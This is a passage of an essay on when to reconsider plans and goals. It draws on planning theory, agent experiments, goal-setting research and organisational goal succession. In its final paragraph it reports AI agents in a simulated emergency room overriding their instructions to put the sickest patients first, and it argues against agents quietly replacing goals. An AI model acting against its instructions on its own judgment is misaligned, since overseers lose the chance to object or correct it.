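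It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that you would have dropped if you had stopped to think. In Bratman's example, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, then finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. Suppose the concert would now be better by 3 units, but rethinking the evening would itself mean a loss of 5. It is then sensible to go to the theatre anyway. If the concert were better by 10, rethinking would be worthwhile. If the person learns that the theatre has closed, they have to think again, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe is impossible.

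But you usually can't tell how much better the concert would be without rethinking the plan. Bratman answers that people rely on habits that determine what makes them reconsider. A habit is reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run, even if it sometimes makes them miss a better option. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report", which you have no general reason to act on once your view of the situation turns out to be wrong. That comparison leaves out the effort it takes to reconsider.

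One objection is that it is a kind of rule-worship to stick to a habit when you can see that rethinking would be better. Bratman tries to avoid this objection by applying his account only to people who haven't deliberated about whether to reconsider. He suspects that someone designing an artificial planner could drop this restriction.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned these ideas into a design for an AI agent. The agent ignores options that conflict with its plans, unless an option meets a condition that makes it worth considering. If the conditions are too easy to meet, the plan no longer saves any thinking, and if they are too strict, the agent sticks to its plan despite important changes.

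The 1988 design does not specify the conditions for reconsidering. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to judge. For example, suppose you have train tickets and a hotel for a Broadway musical, and then a favourite artist announces a show near home. That is reason enough to reconsider the trip, although you may still decide to go. The founder could use a similar signal, such as three buyers in a row asking for a feature she doesn't offer, which she can notice without reviewing her whole strategy.

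### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared two kinds of agent in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes. The holes appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving. "Bold" agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered at every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time thinking. When it changed fast enough, the cautious agents did better, because a bold agent would keep walking toward a hole that had disappeared.

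In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex version of Tileworld, running each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change 51 times. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The advantage was largest at intermediate rates, and could have been due to chance at the slowest and fastest rates.

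Pollack explains the pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has time to think about everything, so commitment saves it little. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so their results could not differ much.

The two studies' results differ for fast-changing worlds, possibly because Pollack's committed agents could still respond to an option that looked important enough, so they ignored less than the boldest agents in the 1991 study did. Both worlds are very simple, so we can't infer anything about an office from the exact rate of change at which commitment stops helping in them.

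Language-model agents show a similar trade-off. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B explore a partly visible network and play a survival game similar to Minecraft. It did best in both when it planned at intermediate intervals. When it planned before every step of the exploration task, it backtracked more than at any other setting. Prompts such as "plan only when necessary" didn't help much, because models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better, and a much smaller model that had learned when to plan slightly outscored Llama-3.3-70B in the game while writing 85% less text.

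*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that, on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned the whole job in advance and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, and used less text.

Other tasks go better when the agent replans at every step. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that pushed a block succeeded in an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. Small errors in its predictions of how the block would move probably built up between replans. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that a language-model agent's success rate fell by 14.96% when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. But that agent had been trained to update its plan at every step, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar routine.

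Frequent replanning seems to help when plans go out of date quickly and the new plans are good. It does harm when each new plan sends the agent in a different direction. All of these experiments varied how often an agent reconsidered its plan for reaching a fixed goal, so they are only indirect evidence about how often to check whether the work still serves its purpose. Purposes also usually go out of date more slowly than plans.

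### A simple rule for the interval

A small calculation shows what the best interval between checks depends on. It is an illustration, not a tested rule. Suppose a check costs c hours, drift begins at a rate of λ per day, and each day of drift wastes L hours. If the founder checks every T days, checking costs c/T hours a day. Drift that begins at a random moment lasts about T/2 days before the next check, so it costs about λLT/2 hours a day. The total is

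cost per day = c/T + λLT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λL))

If a check takes half an hour, drift begins once every ten days, and each day of drift wastes four hours, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 4)) = √2.5, or about 1.6 days.

| Days between checks | Hours a day spent checking | Hours a day lost to drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
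| 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The founder doesn't know how often she drifts, but a rough guess is good enough. If she drifts four times as often as she thinks, she will wait twice as long between checks as she should, and her combined loss from checking and drifting will be only 25% higher than the minimum.

Checks that take less time should be done more often. If asking "What's my goal?" takes one minute, the formula gives an interval of 0.29 days, a little over two hours of an eight-hour day. For a full three-hour session of goal factoring, it gives about four days. That is probably too often, because she would already have caught some of the drift with the quick question.

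The formula also assumes that every check catches the drift. If a check catches it only half the time, drift lasts three times as long on average, and the best interval falls to about 0.9 days. This calculation holds only if the misses are independent. A founder who believes that her small tasks are progress will give the same wrong answer every time, so she needs to ask someone else. She may also stop looking if finding a mistake makes her ashamed. It would help to expect lost purposes, as programmers expect bugs in any complicated program.

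The assumption that drift causes the same loss every day is also doubtful. An AI agent that cancels the wrong customer's order does all the damage at once, so the time to check is just before it cancels anything, regardless of the schedule. Drift probably doesn't begin at a constant rate either. It seems more likely after people reach a milestone, which can make them ease off, or when one AI agent takes over another's work, so checks are more useful at those times.

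### What to do when a check finds a problem

A check is useful only if its result could change what you do. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) applies this to an agent whose plan has broken and that can repair the plan, make a new one, or give up the goal. Suppose repair is better than a new plan by 10 if the damage is slight and worse by 6 if it is serious, and both are equally likely. Without checking, the agent should repair, for an average advantage of 2. If it checks first, it can repair only when the damage is slight, which raises the average to 5. The check adds 3, so it is worth making if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If a new plan were better in both cases, the check would be worth nothing.

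The damage from a broken step depends on how the steps are connected. In a plan of 30 steps that each depend on the one before, a random broken step affects 15.5 steps on average, counting itself. If the plan is instead three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5, and if no step depends on any other, it is 1. A long chain, such as the one between a parent and a classroom, therefore needs more care when something in the middle changes.

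Changing a plan also burdens the people who rely on it. In Tewari's baseline example, half of a 30-step plan is damaged, and repairing it costs about 2.4 more than replacing it, counting the repaired plan's lower quality. But the repair changes about 4 steps, while a new plan changes 24. If each changed step costs other people more than about 0.12, the agent should repair the plan even though the result is worse. As AI makes new plans easier to produce, this burden on others becomes the main reason to keep an old one.

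Tewari tested this mathematical model for consistency, not on working agents. It fits the results of a benchmark of travel-planning agents, in which repairs preserved 86 to 92% of an itinerary and new plans preserved 57 to 65%. New plans succeeded more often than repairs only when the disruption was severe and the planner was the strongest one tested.

### Aiming at the process

Some people argue that you do better by mostly not thinking about your goal. Sports psychologists distinguish three kinds of goal, which *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* illustrates with running. An outcome goal might be to finish first, a performance goal to run 5 km 30 seconds faster, and a process goal to concentrate on some part of your technique.

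*The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (Williamson, Swann and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 27 studies. Process goals improved performance by 1.36 standard deviations, performance goals by 0.44 and outcome goals by 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a process goal would beat about 91% of the comparison group, and the average person with an outcome goal would beat about 54%.

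An effect of 1.36 is suspiciously large. Only five of the studies took place in ordinary sporting settings, 20 were not randomised, and about half lasted a single session. Most participants were beginners, often at darts or golf, where a coach already knows which movements lead to a good throw or swing. The founder has no such coach, and although she can aim to make ten calls a day, nobody has shown that this will bring her customers.

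Research on accountability suggests that whether it is better to judge people on results or on process depends on the task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments in which people expected to be judged either on their results or on how they reached them. Overall, there was no clear difference in performance between the two. But people did 0.48 standard deviations better on complex tasks when they expected to be judged on results, and 0.96 better on simple tasks when they expected to be judged on process.

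This result is also shaky. Only three of the tasks counted as simple, and one of those was thinking of ideas for a new product. The results varied widely within both groups. The listed group sizes also add up to 1,362 people, but the stated total is 1,080, so at least one entry must be wrong.

The two reviews are compatible if process goals work best when the link between the process and the result is already known. When it isn't known, someone still has to check the result. One dieter gave up having a target weight, aimed only to stick to certain eating habits, and lost more than 40 pounds. A critic called this a recipe for lost purposes, which it would have been if the dieter had kept eating salad for a year without losing weight. The founder can likewise count calls during the day and paying customers on Friday.

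### Obliquity and the search for novelty

In *Obliquity* (2010), the economist John Kay argues more broadly that people often reach complex aims best by pursuing something else. One of Kay's main examples is ICI, a British chemicals company that used to describe its purpose as the responsible application of chemistry. In the 1990s it announced that it would maximise value for its shareholders instead. Its share price peaked a few years later and then fell, and a Dutch company bought what was left in 2008. Kay argues that ICI made more money for shareholders when it was trying to do good chemistry.

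Kay chose this example knowing how it ended, and firms that put their product first and went bankrupt are easier to forget. ICI was also under pressure from investors before it changed its aim, so its troubles may have caused the change rather than resulted from it. Even if good chemistry was the best way to make a profit, it was still a means to that end, and someone had to notice if it stopped working. Kay's argument supports not judging each laboratory experiment by this quarter's profit, but it gives much less support for ignoring the accounts altogether.

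The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go further in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), arguing that an ambitious objective misleads because the steps toward it rarely resemble it. In a 2011 experiment, they evolved simulated robots to navigate a maze. One method kept the robots that ended up closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept the robots that ended up somewhere new. In a hard maze, where the direct route led into dead ends, the first method succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39.

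The maze shows that straight-line distance is a bad measure of progress, but not necessarily that the objective is bad. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents did much better once the measure took barriers into account. Novelty search also depended on the walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze so that robots could wander off indefinitely, both methods nearly always failed, because robots could always find new places that were no closer to the exit. The researchers also still needed the objective to recognise which robot had succeeded.

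Stanley and Lehman's argument is strongest for discoveries where nobody knows what the steps look like, and they accept that objectives work for modest aims. Finding ten customers is a modest aim. A scientist trying to cure a poorly understood disease has more reason to follow an odd result that serves no current plan, and a strict weekly check might prevent that. One remedy is to set aside some time for exploring and check only how much time it takes.

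### The March of Dimes

Sometimes the right response to a check is to change the goal. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, paid for the care of patients and for research that included Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955, a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. The organisation had thousands of local chapters and would soon have little polio left to fight.

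In *The Volunteers* (1957), a study of volunteers at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the sociologist David Sills expected the organisation to find a new aim, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. In 1958 it announced a wider programme that included birth defects, which became its main concern. Sociologists call this goal succession, because the organisation replaced an aim it had largely achieved.

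The change was defensible because the organisation announced it, its experience of funding medical research was useful for the new aim, and anyone who cared only about polio could stop giving. Still, a cynic would say that an organisation with staff and offices will always find a reason to continue, and this one could have closed and let its donors choose another cause.

The Townsend clubs, by contrast, took up new activities without openly choosing them as a goal. They formed in the 1930s to campaign for generous old-age pensions, and lost most of their support after the government introduced Social Security. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger found in 1955 that the remaining clubs had turned to social events and to selling vitamins to raise money, though their leaders still spoke of pensions.

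### Learning what you want by trying to get it

The March of Dimes changed its aim because it had succeeded. The philosopher John Dewey thought that people should also revise their aims while pursuing them. An aim is a guess about what will be worth having, and people learn what it involves and what they must give up for it by trying the means.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey uses Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork to argue that whether an end is worth pursuing depends on the means it requires. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people find that the pigs taste good. They then build more houses, put pigs in them and burn them down. This is absurd because the people value houses too. They should learn either to cook pork differently or to want it less.

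Similarly, the founder may find after a month of sales calls that running a company is mostly work she hates, and that she really wanted to build things. An engineering job could then serve her better than ten customers would. Giving up the company wouldn't conflict with the argument that a rational agent protects its final goals, because the company was probably never her final goal.

Dewey asks people to revise an aim in light of its consequences. Without that requirement, his view could excuse almost anything, since any slide into easier work can be described as learning what one really wants. A Soviet factory that made tiny shoes could claim to have learned that tiny shoes were better. But its managers avoided looking at the consequences, and they would have had to give up the claim if they had asked who could wear the shoes.

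### Telling revision from drift

These cases suggest asking whether anyone noticed the change when it happened, whether there was a reason for it besides ease, and whether the people the goal served would accept it.

| Change | Noticed at the time? | A reason besides ease? | Acceptable to those the goal served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March of Dimes turns to birth defects | Yes, publicly | Yes, the vaccine worked | Probably, since donors could stop giving |
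| The Townsend clubs turn to social events and vitamins | Not openly | To keep the clubs going | Perhaps to members, but not to other pensioners |
| The cooperative farm sells to distant buyers | Yes | Yes, it would otherwise have closed | Partly, since poor families still benefited |
| The founder does small tasks | Not until her friend asked | No | No, she wanted the important tasks done |
| The founder drops a product nobody wants | Yes | Yes, buyers turned it down | Yes, if her investors and staff agree |

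People can invent a reason for a change after noticing it, so it is safer to write down in advance what would justify one. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that an AI agent's software record why a commitment is still active and what event would allow the agent to continue it, hand it over, suspend it or abandon it. The founder might write, "Stop selling this if 50 buyers turn it down." If she then wants to stop after three unpleasant calls, she can see that she dislikes phone calls but has learned very little about the product.

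If two goals are equally valuable, it makes sense to switch to the easier one. But a change toward easier work needs a closer look, because people would be tempted to make it even if it were a mistake.

The views of other people matter more when the goal belongs to them. The AI agents that put the sickest patients first in the simulated emergency room, against their instructions, had a good reason. But an agent that quietly replaces a goal whenever it thinks it has a good reason will also do so when the reason is bad, and its employer will have no chance to object. An agent that thinks a goal is wrong should say so, decline to do anything seriously harmful, and let someone with the authority choose a new one.
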